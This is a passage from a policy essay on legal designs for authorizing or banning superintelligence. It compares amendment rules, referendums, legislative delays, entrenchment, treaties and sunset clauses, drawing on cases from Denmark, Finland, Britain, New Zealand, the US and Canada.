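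Tsebelis found that a constitution one standard deviation more rigid than another had about a third of a standard deviation fewer amendments. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but rigidity alone accounts for only about 11% of the variation between countries. On this estimate, Sweden's reform would have a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and adding a referendum would have roughly three times that effect. Countries with rigid rules seldom amend their constitutions, while countries with flexible rules may amend often or hardly ever, because they may have no reason to make changes even when the rules allow them. Tsebelis also asked experts to rate the importance of each country's amendments and found, as he expected, that rigidity mattered more for important ones.

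The studies disagree partly because Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where rulers can ignore the amendment rule. They also treated the threshold and the number of approving bodies as separate variables. Countries that require more bodies to approve an amendment, such as a second chamber, tend to set lower thresholds, so a high threshold alone need not mean a rigid constitution.

The main dispute is over Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture, which is a country's past amendment rate. *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter of a later book by Tsebelis, finds that most democracies kept the same amendment rules when they adopted a new constitution. The past rate may therefore reflect the old rules rather than the country's attitudes. Tsebelis invented data in which the rules mattered by design and analysed them using Ginsburg and Melton's method. With 100 cases,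 the estimated effects of the rules shrank or changed sign, and the effect of the past rate was overestimated. The measure also gives odd results for particular countries. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that it makes American culture look fossilized, because nobody amended the short-lived Articles of Confederation that preceded the present constitution.

Better measures may still show that culture matters. Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used surveys of national attitudes to study up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found more amendments in individualistic societies and fewer in those that dislike uncertainty. Tsebelis doubts the surveys because countries that score as individualistic on them also collect more income tax, which is hard to explain.

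The legal scholar Richard Albert objects that written rules are only part of any procedure, because unwritten customs can make amendment easier or harder. Tsebelis replies that such customs behave like random errors, which cancel out across 100 countries. That is a good answer for comparing many countries, but a drafter is writing for one, and its customs could matter more than its text. For decades, Sweden's parties amended the constitution by agreement, although the rules let a bare majority do it alone.

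On balance, this evidence suggests that harder rules modestly reduce change in democracies. None of these studies examined whether the blocked amendments deserved to fail, so a drafter can't use them to judge whether a rule prevents more false approvals than it causes false refusals. Tsebelis's index also treats a referendum and an intervening election as equally hard, but Virginia's voters rejected nine amendments that had already survived an election, which suggests that the referendum is harder.

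### What voters can add

A referendum lets voters consent directly, which no legislative majority can do for them. If superintelligence could end or transform everyone's life, there is a strong case for asking the people who would bear the risk. A vote solely on whether to authorize it is the clearest test of "strong public buy-in". Voters may also reject what their representatives overwhelmingly support, as the Danes did with the Maastricht Treaty.

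Critics answer that voters don't know enough. Moldovanu and Rosar quote Rogoff's judgment that the British had no real idea what they were voting on in 2016, and the biologist Richard Dawkins's view that voters are too fickle to settle such a question by a majority of less than two thirds. A large electorate doesn't make up for this if most people take their view of a technical question from a few parties, newspapers and campaigns.

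Voters in a referendum also have to accept or reject the whole permission, whereas a legislator who finds one of the safety tests too weak can propose a better one. A government can't show the electorate secret evidence, such as a developer's design or an intelligence report about a rival state, but a committee of legislators could study it in closed session.

Supporters of referendums can use the last objection as an argument for holding one. If the case for building superintelligence depends on a secret intelligence report, most legislators won't have checked it either, and a public vote forces the government to make a case that outsiders can examine. But some secret evidence would be a reason to refuse permission, such as a flaw in the developer's security that publication would help thieves exploit. An independent body could read such evidence and publish its conclusion before the vote,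 although the public would have to trust that body.

The legislature should settle the text first, after its committees have had the chance to amend it, and the referendum should come last. With this order, some members may pass a bill they doubt and leave the voters to stop it. A recorded vote and a high threshold in the legislature would make that harder to excuse.

A yes vote can also make a permission harder to withdraw. After the 2016 referendum, many British politicians who thought leaving the European Union was a mistake felt bound to go through with it, although the result was not legally binding. Legislators who learned of a new danger halfway through a training run might feel the same pressure. The ballot question should therefore ask voters to allow the act, not order it, and state that the legislature can withdraw permission at any time by simple majority.

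## Applying the rules to an ordinary law and keeping them in force

Nearly all the two-vote rules described so far apply only to constitutional change. Permission to build superintelligence would probably be granted by an ordinary law, which most parliaments can pass by simple majority in a single round of voting. Sweden's Riksdag, for example, must wait for an election before it can change the Instrument of Government, but it could permit a training run without one.

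A drafter who wants more protection has to attach a delay or a higher threshold to one kind of ordinary law, as several countries have done. It is harder to stop a later majority from removing the requirement when it becomes inconvenient.

### Delays for ordinary laws

Denmark has the closest model. Section 73 of its constitution protects private property. In the ACE Project's English text, it lets one third of the Folketing (60 of 179 members) delay a bill on expropriation, the compulsory purchase of property by the state. Members must demand the delay within three weekdays of the final vote. The bill then can't receive royal assent until a newly elected Folketing has passed it again.

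In May 1977 the Folketing passed a bill to let local councils expropriate land for planned urban development. Seventy-three members invoked section 73, according to *Forslag til Lov om ekspropriation til byudvikling* (1979) in Folketingstidende, the parliament's official record. The environment minister reintroduced the bill unchanged in December 1979, two months after an election.

The debate that followed, in Folketingstidende (1980), shows that the election had settled little. The parties that had opposed the bill in 1977 still opposed it. The minister regretted that the election result had not changed the position of the parties that had asked to hear from voters, but he still saw a solid majority for the bill. The delay had some use, because parliament had meanwhile stopped taxing expropriation compensation as special income, and a Social Democrat argued that this removed one of the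 opponents' objections.

The Christian People's Party offered to support the bill if the minister limited it to undeveloped land. A supporter of the bill from another party warned that changing anything might mean starting again. The second vote therefore discouraged a compromise that might have widened support for the bill.

Another member described the case as one of the few in which a large minority had used section 73 to delay a law. A minority can also threaten to use the section. Later in 1980, Folketingstidende records a speaker in the debate on an urban renewal bill accusing the housing minister of turning section 73 into a bargaining chip. The minister had stated on the record what he would do if the bill received assent.

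Finland gave a minority much wider power. Until September 1992, one third of its parliament (67 of 200 members) could defer an ordinary bill. For most of the time this rule was in force, a deferred bill waited until after the next election. By the end, it waited only until the annual session after next. In either case, the bill became law only if parliament then passed it unchanged.

*From Qualified Majority to Simple Majority* (Mattila 1997) reports that members deferred an average of 1.5 bills a year between 1917 and 1986, or roughly 100 in all. The indirect effect was larger, because a government needed two thirds of the votes to be sure of passing a bill on time. It therefore negotiated every controversial bill with the opposition, and usually dropped the bill if the talks failed. Mattila measured a party's voting power by how often its votes would be decisive. By this measure, the repeal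 left the opposition with no power if a majority government's members all vote together.

The rule was meant to protect the constitution from a socialist takeover. In the early 1990s left-wing parties used it to block cuts in welfare spending, and parliament abolished it. People who give a third of a legislature the power to delay a superintelligence bill can't know who will make up that third in 30 years.

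Ireland's article 27 has more conditions and covers only bills that the Dáil, the lower house, has passed over the objections of the Seanad, the upper house. A majority of senators and at least one third of the Dáil can then petition the president not to sign the bill. If the president agrees that the bill is important enough to put to the people, it needs approval within 18 months, either in a referendum or by a resolution of a newly elected Dáil.

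Before the 2013 referendum on abolishing the Seanad, TheJournal.ie's *Why will abolishing the Seanad mean deleting Article 27 from the Constitution?* noted that nobody had ever used Article 27. Gallagher (2012), in *‘Forcing a referendum’ on the next EU treaty via Article 27*, explains that using it would be difficult because the government had begun the term with 113 of the Dáil's 166 seats. That left 53 opposition members, and a petition needed 56. The government also held half the Seanad.

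Even a successful petition might not stop the bill. The referendum blocks it only if most of those voting reject it and the no votes equal at least one third of the electorate. If 60% vote no, turnout must be at least 55.6%. Gallagher adds that if voters block the bill, the government can still call an election and have the new Dáil pass it.

Sweden can delay some ordinary laws without holding an election. If a bill would restrict certain constitutional rights, any ten members of the Riksdag can have it held for twelve months, unless five sixths of those voting choose to pass it at once. Opponents have used this power rarely, and mainly against surveillance bills. In 2007 they delayed a bill allowing the state to intercept communications that cross the border by cable. The Riksdag passed it in June 2008 by 143 to 138, amid large protests, and the government agreed that autumn to tighten the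 law's safeguards. In 2011 a minority delayed a bill requiring telephone and internet companies to store customers' data. It passed a year later by 233 to 41.

In Britain, the House of Lords can delay a bill for about a year under the Parliament Acts. Seven Acts became law without the Lords' consent between 1914 and 2004. The Commons used the procedure in the Parliament Act 1911 to pass one of them, the Parliament Act 1949, which halved the original delay of about two years. Opponents of a ban on fox hunting challenged the 1949 Act in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), and Britain's highest court upheld it.

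| Rule | Who can impose the delay | How the bill can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, section 73 | One third of all members | Second vote after an election |
| Finland, until 1992 | One third of all members | Second vote after an election, or later after a shorter wait |
| Ireland, article 27 | Most senators and one third of the Dáil, if the president agrees | Referendum, or a vote of a new Dáil |
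| Sweden, laws limiting rights | Ten members | Vote after twelve months, or five sixths at once |
| Britain, Parliament Acts | The House of Lords | Second passage through the Commons in the next session |

In each of these countries, the delay happens only if somebody asks for it or refuses consent. This spares uncontroversial bills, but in a panic too few members may object for the delay to hold. In the imaginary vote of 300 to 49 to permit superintelligence, the 49 opponents would be far short of the 117 members needed under a one-third rule. Sweden's rule would let any ten of them ask for a delay, but the 300 supporters would exceed the five sixths needed to override it. A delay meant to prevent a panicked authorization therefore has to be automatic.

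A trigger would work better for a close vote. If the Riksdag passed the bill by 168 to 165, opponents could easily find 117 members, but they would only gain time, because the 168 supporters would win again if they kept their seats and didn't change their minds.

Under section 42 of the Danish constitution, one third of the Folketing can send most ordinary bills to a referendum, though not expropriation bills. Opponents of four land laws did so in 1963, and voters rejected all four. In urgent cases, a law can take effect before the referendum and lapse if voters reject it. This is reasonable for a law whose effects stop when it lapses, but it would not work for permission to release a model's weights, because the release could not be undone.

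### Two thirds in Britain, until an ordinary Act

Denmark, Ireland and Sweden put their delays in their constitutions, which an ordinary majority can't change. If a country writes an authorization rule into an ordinary statute instead, a later statute may override it. Under the traditional British doctrine, Parliament can make any law except one that binds a later Parliament, and if two Acts conflict, the later one prevails.

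The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 tested how well a threshold in an ordinary statute constrains a government. It set elections five years apart and allowed an early one if two thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or 434 of 650, voted for it. A vote of no confidence could also lead to one. Theresa May won the two-thirds vote in April 2017, by 522 to 13. Boris Johnson, who led a minority government during the dispute over leaving the European Union, could not get enough votes in autumn 2019.

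| Date in 2019 | Vote in the Commons | Votes required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 298 to 56 | 434 | Failed |
| 9 September | 293 to 46 | 434 | Failed |
| 28 October | 299 to 70 | 434 | Failed |
| 29 October | 438 to 20, on a bill | A simple majority | Passed |

The bill of 29 October became the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019, which set an election for 12 December without changing the two-thirds rule. The old threshold had mattered, even though the final vote exceeded two thirds, because Labour had been able to prevent an election by abstaining. Once two smaller opposition parties were willing to support a bill, the government no longer needed Labour, and Labour's leaders decided to back an election they probably could not stop.

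Still, the threshold delayed the election by eight weeks. Johnson had wanted to hold it in mid-October, before Britain was due to leave the European Union. A rule that a determined majority can evade may still delay a decision until that majority forms. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

A British ban on superintelligence would be just as easy to bypass, even if lifting it required a two-thirds vote in the Commons. A later government could pass an Act by simple majority that permitted one named developer to proceed "notwithstanding" the ban.

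Courts might prevent a government from lifting the ban through an obscure clause in a trade bill, but the government could still lift it openly. Since *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), English courts have treated some statutes as constitutional, so that a later Act overrides them only if its wording is clear. A court might not put an AI law in that category.

Another view is that Parliament can change the procedure its successors must follow to make law, but can't limit what laws they make. On this view, a law requiring a referendum before repeal only changes the procedure. Some of the judges in *Jackson* were sympathetic to this view, though they did not need to decide whether it was correct.

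The idea has worked in New South Wales. In 1929 the Australian state's parliament passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish its upper chamber or to repeal the requirement itself. After a new government won the 1930 election, both chambers passed bills to repeal the requirement and abolish the upper chamber, without holding a referendum. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), the Privy Council in London ruled that the governor could not lawfully assent to the bills. Voters rejected abolition in a 1961 referendum.

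The state's parliament was bound because a superior British statute required it to follow any "manner and form" that its own laws laid down. Britain's Parliament has no statute above it, so the case doesn't settle whether such a requirement would bind it. The case does show the value of applying a referendum requirement to its own repeal. Otherwise, the new government could have repealed the requirement and then abolished the chamber without a referendum.

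### New Zealand's unprotected threshold

New Zealand has relied on an unprotected clause of this kind since 1956. Its electoral law lists a few reserved provisions, including the voting age, the length of parliament's term and the method of drawing districts. Parliament can change them only with the votes of three quarters of all members or a majority in a referendum. But the section that imposes this requirement isn't on the list, so parliament could repeal it by a simple majority and then change the voting age the same way.

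No government has done so. The major parties agreed on the provisions in 1956 and have treated the threshold as binding ever since. Both want to keep it because each expects to lose some elections and doesn't want the winner to rewrite the electoral rules. The parties would have no such shared interest in an AI ban if one firmly supported it and the other firmly opposed it.

In November 2022 New Zealand's parliament came close to entrenching a safeguard against privatising water services. The Labour government was moving these services from local councils to four new public bodies, and the Greens feared that a later government would privatise them. The Greens proposed a clause requiring the votes of 60% of all members, or a referendum, to remove the safeguard. Labour voted for the clause during a late sitting under urgency.

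The threshold was set at 60% because of the votes available. New Zealand's parliamentary rules require a clause demanding a special majority to win that same majority in committee. Labour and the Greens together held about 62% of the seats, so they could pass a 60% clause but not a 75% one.

Constitutional lawyers objected that the clause took a device reserved for the electoral system and used it in an ordinary policy dispute. They argued that if Labour could protect public ownership of water, the next government could protect tax cuts or prison sentences, and elections would gradually decide less. About two weeks later the government called the clause a mistake and removed it. In February 2024 a new government repealed the whole water scheme by simple majority.

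A ban on superintelligence is also a policy, so its supporters need an answer to the lawyers' objection. They can argue that the special threshold would apply only to an act that may leave later parliaments with nothing to decide. That argument covers very few policies, and it would not have covered the water clause, because a later government could buy the pipes back. Pointing to the number of members who support the ban is not enough, because popular taxes also have many supporters.

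### Chamber rules and statutes in the United States

The American constitution allows each chamber of Congress to make its own rules, so a chamber can require a larger majority without passing a law. The Senate, for example, requires 60 votes to end debate on most bills, which makes possible the delaying tactic called the filibuster. Under the same rule, ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules takes two thirds of the senators voting, which appears to make the rule itself hard to change.

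In November 2013 Senate Democrats got around the rule without changing its text. The presiding officer ruled that ending debate on a nomination required 60 votes, and the majority voted 52 to 48 to overturn that ruling for all nominations except those to the Supreme Court. In April 2017 Republicans removed the Supreme Court exception, also by 52 to 48. Both parties have so far kept the 60-vote requirement for most legislation, largely because each expects to need it when in the minority.

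In 1995 the House of Representatives adopted a rule requiring three fifths of those voting to raise income tax rates. A Democratic majority removed it in January 2019, and a Republican majority restored it in January 2023. While the rule is in force, a simple majority can still waive it in the resolution that sets the terms of debate, and has done so. When members challenged the rule, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1997, partly because a simple majority could set the rule aside at any time.

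A chamber rule could still be useful. It might let any member object to a superintelligence bill that lacked an expert finding or had not been public for six months. The majority could override the objection, but only by a recorded vote on whether to skip the safeguard. This would protect against carelessness with little burden on the chamber, but would do little to stop a majority from skipping the safeguard deliberately.

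A statute can bind the executive more firmly than it binds Congress. In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization unless two thirds of the senators present consent or an Act of Congress allows it. The two-thirds requirement limits only the president, because a later Congress can approve withdrawal or repeal the restriction by passing an ordinary law.

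Some lawyers believe that withdrawing from treaties is the president's decision and that Congress can't restrict it. A law forbidding a federal department to license superintelligence would be less open to legal challenge, because the department's licensing power would come from Congress. Congress could expressly state that the department proposed by Sanders and Casar has no power to permit superintelligence, so that an official under pressure could not permit it by regulation after legislators had refused.

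### The dispute over binding successors

American courts generally hold that one Congress can't stop a later one from repealing its laws. In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that this principle has no good foundation. They pointed out that it isn't in the Constitution's text, and that legislatures routinely bind their successors by other means, such as borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay, signing contracts, starting wars and building dams. It is hard to explain why a legislature may commit its successors to 30 years of debt but not to a two-thirds vote.

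John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that the constitution gives each new Congress the full power to legislate. (This John Roberts was a law professor, not the chief justice.) Otherwise, a party that expected to lose the next election could entrench its whole programme by simple majority before leaving office, and the newly elected Congress could not govern.

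In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport also rejected entrenchment by ordinary statute, but they did not object to supermajorities themselves. They argued that a rule should be hard to repeal only if it was equally hard to adopt, because a measure that had to win two thirds of the vote is more likely to be good than one that won 51%. New Zealand's parliamentary rules apply the same principle, and Sweden's Riksdag followed it voluntarily when it passed its two-thirds requirement with 284 votes out of 349.

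Under this test, 51 members could not impose a ban that 66 can't lift. Supporters of a ban could pass it soon by a narrow vote, without the threshold's protection, or wait until they had two thirds. They could also pass an ordinary ban first, which would change the default at once, and add the threshold in a separate bill when enough members supported it.

Posner and Vermeule's comparison with debts and dams is stronger for superintelligence if later legislators could not undo a permission after a developer had acted on it. Such a permission would bind them more completely than any voting threshold could. A legislature can still act under a two-thirds rule if it finds the votes, but even a unanimous one might be unable to act against an uncontrollable system. Anyone who objects to one parliament binding another should therefore worry at least as much about the authorization as about the rule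 restricting it.

Courts might still not enforce the rule. Judges decide whether a law is valid under the existing constitution, and they may not be persuaded by an argument about the stakes. That argument is better addressed to legislators deciding whether to respect a threshold they could lawfully ignore.

### Belgium's temporary clause

Placing the rule in a constitution solves most of these problems, but Belgium bypassed its own constitutional amendment procedure in 2012. Before the June 2010 election, the outgoing parliament had listed the articles open to revision, including article 195, which contains that procedure.

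After the election the parties took 541 days to form a government. Their agreement would transfer powers to the regions, and it required changes to articles not on the list. The normal procedure would have required another election. Instead, in March 2012, parliament used its authority over article 195 to add a temporary clause. The clause allowed only that parliament to revise further articles, for stated purposes and by the usual two-thirds majorities.

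The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, reviewed the manoeuvre in June 2012. It correctly found that parliament had followed the required procedure. Article 195 had been on the list, voters had elected a new parliament, and both chambers had reached two thirds. The clause was also narrow and temporary. But nobody voting in the June 2010 election could have known which articles the new parliament would open.

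An authorization rule could fail in the same way. Parliament might hold its first vote on a harmless-looking revision of the procedure and then, after the election, adopt a version that exempted one developer from any further vote. Requiring the same text at both votes would prevent this trick.

A stronger safeguard would delay any change to the procedure until after another election, so that the parliament that made the change could not use it. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution similarly prevents any law that changes the pay of members of Congress from taking effect until after an election of representatives.

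Congress satisfied that rule with a 1989 law that adjusts members' pay automatically each year. In 1994 a federal appeals court held that the law had taken effect after the 1990 election and that the later annual adjustments needed no further election. A permission for superintelligence could contain a similar formula, for example by allowing training runs up to whatever size a regulator set each year. A single vote and one intervening election would then authorize a series of systems that no legislator had considered. The permission should therefore state the size limit as a number.

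### Where to put the rule

A drafter can place an authorization rule in a chamber's rules, an ordinary statute, a constitution or a treaty.

| Form | What adopting it takes | How a later government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber rule | One vote in one chamber | A simple majority waives or reinterprets it |
| Ordinary statute | The normal procedure for a law | A later statute repeals it or makes an exception |
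| Constitutional amendment | In the United States, two thirds of both chambers and 38 of 50 states; in Sweden, two votes and an election | A narrow definition, a temporary clause or a lenient court |
| Treaty | Agreement with other governments, then approval at home | Withdrawal after a notice period, or open breach |

In general, the forms that are easiest to adopt are also the easiest to evade. A constitutional amendment is the strongest protection within one country, but it may come too late. In the United States, 34 senators or 13 states can block an amendment that would protect a ban, so developers could easily keep one from passing. Britain does not have this option because it has no constitution that stands above ordinary Acts of Parliament.

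A treaty works differently because evading it has consequences abroad. Even if a prime minister wins a vote in Parliament, the other parties to the treaty may impose sanctions or start building their own systems. But the treaty may not bind legislators at home. British courts apply Acts of Parliament even when they breach a treaty, and in the United States a later federal statute overrides an earlier treaty in domestic law. Dutch courts, by contrast, must set aside a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone.

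The exit clause largely determines how long a treaty's protection lasts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Three months is much shorter than the delay under any of the two-vote rules, so a country with a strict authorization procedure should apply it to leaving the treaty too.

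Some treaties have no exit clause. The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 2006 and a year later joined one such treaty, a United Nations protocol that forbids the penalty. In March 2017 its House of Representatives voted by 217 to 54 to bring the penalty back. The bill stalled in the Senate, where opponents argued partly that it would break the protocol. They might have stopped it anyway, but the treaty gave them an argument that did not depend on anyone's view of the death penalty.

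Few governments would give up the right to leave a treaty on superintelligence, since each would fear that another was cheating. A more realistic treaty would allow withdrawal after a long notice period, such as two years, and forbid the departing country from starting a training run during that time. Other governments would have time to respond, but they would need inspectors to check that the country was complying.

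Whichever form the ban takes, the statute should say that it stays in force even if a court strikes down the two-thirds majority needed to lift it. Otherwise, a court that decides one parliament can't require a two-thirds vote in later ones might strike down the whole law. With this provision, developers would still need an Act of Parliament to begin, even if a simple majority could pass it.

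## Using sunset and reauthorization clauses

A rule that makes permission hard to obtain has no further effect once the legislature grants that permission. If the permission has no end date, anyone who later regrets it has to pass a repeal. A sunset clause reverses that burden, because the permission ends on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to reauthorize it.

A sunset clause makes a large difference where a bill has to clear several hurdles. Because most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, 41 senators who supported a permanent permission could protect it from repeal. If the same permission had a sunset, 41 senators who opposed it could end it by refusing to let a renewal come to a vote.

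A sunset on a ban shifts the burden the other way:

| Law in force | If the legislature does nothing | Who has to win a vote to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Permission without an end date | Development stays legal | Opponents of development |
| Permission with a sunset | The ban applies again | Supporters of development |
| Ban without an end date | The ban stays | Supporters of development |
| Ban with a sunset | Development becomes legal | Opponents of development |

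Negotiators often offer a sunset as a concession to win the last few votes for a bill. In a ban on superintelligence, it would be a major concession, since developers could wait for the ban to expire under a legislature too busy or divided to renew it. A clause that requires members to debate the ban every few years, but keeps it in force unless they vote to repeal it, would allow the same reconsideration without that risk.

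The second row of the table also depends on there being a ban to return to. A drafter should therefore write the permission as a temporary exception to the ban. If the legislature instead repealed the ban for two years, lawyers could later dispute whether the ban came back when the repeal expired.

*After the sunset* argues that temporary legislation affects behaviour after it expires, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. A lapsed ban might leave many researchers unwilling to build superintelligence, but one willing developer would be enough to build it.

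### Learning, leverage and routine renewal

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen set out the main case for laws that expire. He argues that they let legislators act on what they know, watch what happens, and decide again with better information. The expiry date also gives legislators leverage over the executive, because officials who want to keep a power must ask the legislature to renew it. Gersen favours a presumption that laws responding to newly recognised risks should be temporary.

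That presumption should not be applied mechanically to put the sunset on the ban, even though a ban responds to a new risk. Learning in stages works only if the legislature can still act on what it learns. If a ban lapses by accident and a developer builds the system, legislators may never reach the next stage. The expiry should therefore leave in place whichever policy legislators can still change.

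Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who studies experimental laws, has proposed using temporary rules to keep up with new technology. In *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (2021), she describes the regulatory sandbox, in which a few companies get temporary waivers from the usual rules so that regulators can observe a product on a small scale. She generally advises favouring innovation when in doubt, but *The innovation state* (2015), a short summary of her argument, limits this advice to doubt about which rules are best and excludes doubt about risks to public health or safety. For technologies that may be dangerous, she suggests a "sunrise clause", which sets out safety constraints before the technology arrives. Authorizing superintelligence is closer to that case than to a sandbox, because nobody could confine an escaped system to a few participating companies.

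Kysar (2011) disputes that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. An expiration date doesn't by itself produce a study of the law, and busy members may extend the law without reading a study even when they have one. Bar-Siman-Tov notes that few empirical studies examine temporary legislation in practice, so neither side has much systematic evidence.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* presents a model that helps explain why some renewals are routine. In the model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law lapsed, rather than on the temporary policy itself. Members who think a temporary law is poor will still renew it if they think its absence would be worse. A sunset clause is therefore a real test of a law only while enough legislators could accept letting it lapse.

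### Canada's five-year override

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature declare that a law operates despite certain Charter rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature re-enacts it. The Charter requires an election at least every five years, except in war or insurrection, so voters normally choose a new legislature before any renewal. The declaration and its renewal each need only a simple majority.

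Quebec has used the clause most, but has not always renewed it. In December 1988 it overrode freedom of expression to keep a ban on English on outdoor commercial signs. A United Nations committee later criticised the law, and in 1993, when the override was about to expire, the government replaced the law with one that allowed other languages if French was predominant.

Bill 21, Quebec's secularism law, has lasted longer. Since June 2019 it has barred teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The governing party won the 2022 election and renewed the override in 2024. The next renewal is due in 2029.

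On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of the law. All seven judges struck down its requirement that members of the provincial legislature sit with their faces uncovered. According to *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Torys, four of the seven held that courts may declare that a law infringes rights even while an override protects it. A different majority of four declined to do so in this case. The federal government had also asked the court to prevent legislatures from using repeated renewals to destroy a right permanently. The court refused, according to a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, *Supreme Court of Canada Ruling on Quebec Secularism Law Leaves Legal Ambiguity*.

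The law's opponents now have to win politically. The chair of the school board that led the challenge told CityNews that Quebec has a minority government and that the question would come up again in 2029 (*Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law*, 2026). But Maddock, in *Judges should stay out of Quebec’s notwithstanding clause fight*, an opinion article that defends the clause, says 65% of voters support the ban on religious symbols and expects legislators to keep renewing it while that support holds. Law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron argued in CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) that minorities cannot simply rely on the ballot box to protect their rights.

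An election before renewal lets a majority drop a measure it has come to dislike, but it doesn't protect anyone from a measure the majority likes. For superintelligence, such an election would help if voters had turned against the project, but not if most of them had failed to notice a danger. The declarations that four judges were willing to allow suggest a partial remedy. An independent body could publish its view of the permission before members vote on whether to continue it, even if that view doesn't bind them.

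### American surveillance after its expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. Since some of those foreigners are in touch with Americans, the agencies collect Americans' messages too, and the FBI can search for them without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an end date and has renewed it three times for at least two years:

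| Year | House | Senate | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293 to 129 | 69 to 28 | December 2012 |
| 2012 | 301 to 118 | 73 to 23 | December 2017 |
| 2018 | 256 to 164 | 65 to 34 | December 2023, later extended to April 2024 |
| 2024 | 273 to 147 | 60 to 34 | April 2026 |

The renewals of the surveillance powers stopped in 2026. On the night of 16 April the House leadership lost votes on a five-year extension and then on an 18-month one, when about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in opposition. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that shortly after two in the morning the House agreed to a ten-day extension by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate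 path is unclear* (2026) reports that the Speaker had attached an unrelated ban on a digital dollar to win over reluctant Republicans, and that the Senate's majority leader had already called the ban unacceptable.

Another short extension moved the expiry date to 12 June. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218. Democrats opposed it because they did not want to renew the power while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting head of intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

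Surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed because the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. A special court had approved a year of collection on 17 March, five weeks before the April deadline, which allows the agencies to continue until March 2027. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, points out that during an earlier, brief lapse in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under the expired law, and a court ruled that the order still applied. The newsletter Banner and Backbone reports in *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* that the director of national intelligence testified after the November 2026 elections that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

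A sunset clause for superintelligence would be nearly useless if the same transitional clause let licences outlast the authorization. If the authorization expired in June, a developer with a one-year licence issued in March would have nine more months, which could be long enough to complete a training run. Every licence should therefore expire no later than the law that allowed it.

The expiry dates did give Congress leverage. It used the 2024 renewal to make legally binding the approvals that the FBI's own rules already required before staff searched for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's own count of such searches as 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its procedures before the 2024 law, so the law doesn't explain the whole drop, though officials who knew a renewal was coming had a reason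 to behave well.

Leverage also depends on who will hold power at the next vote. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted the old Congress to renew the section before it left, and expected a "very different" law if it did not. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes how civil liberties groups wanted to wait because the new majority might insist on warrants. President Trump had made his support for renewal conditional on an elections bill. Congress had not renewed the section by 4 December.

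The record on learning is worse, because the public could not read the most relevant evidence while Congress was debating renewal. That evidence was the court's March 2026 ruling, which reportedly criticised search tools that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals required since 2024. IBTimes UK reports that the government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, and that by late October it had done neither. A law authorizing superintelligence could prevent this by barring any renewal vote until the required safety report has been public for three months, and by having the permission lapse if the report is late.

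### Finland's border and Britain's armed forces

Finland's 2024 border law, which passed with two votes more than the required five-sixths majority, was due to expire after one year. In June 2025 parliament used the same procedure to extend it to the end of 2026. The government had not used the law's powers in the first year because it had already closed the entire land border with Russia.

So parliament renewed the law without having seen it work. The first year had given supporters and opponents no evidence about whether it was a useful precaution or unnecessary. A high threshold didn't stop the renewal, because most of the parties that had wanted the law in 2024 still wanted it. A two-year permission to train a superintelligence could also come up for renewal without evidence of how it worked, if the developer spent those two years building a data centre.

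British law on military discipline has had an expiry date for more than three centuries. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament then authorized military discipline through a series of Mutiny Acts, each lasting about a year, so that a king who stopped calling Parliament would lose his legal power to punish mutineers. Parliament now passes an Armed Forces Act every five years, and both Houses approve an order in each year between to keep the law in force. Orders under the 2021 Act could extend it only to the end of 2026.

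Renewal became routine long ago, because no government or serious opposition wants an army in which commanders can't enforce orders. The five-yearly Armed Forces Act still guarantees an opportunity for reform. In 2021, for instance, Parliament used it to give public bodies new duties towards service families. But nobody expects Parliament to refuse renewal, and if hospitals or the armed forces came to rely on a superintelligence, votes on renewing its authorization could become just as predictable.

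### The arithmetic of renewal

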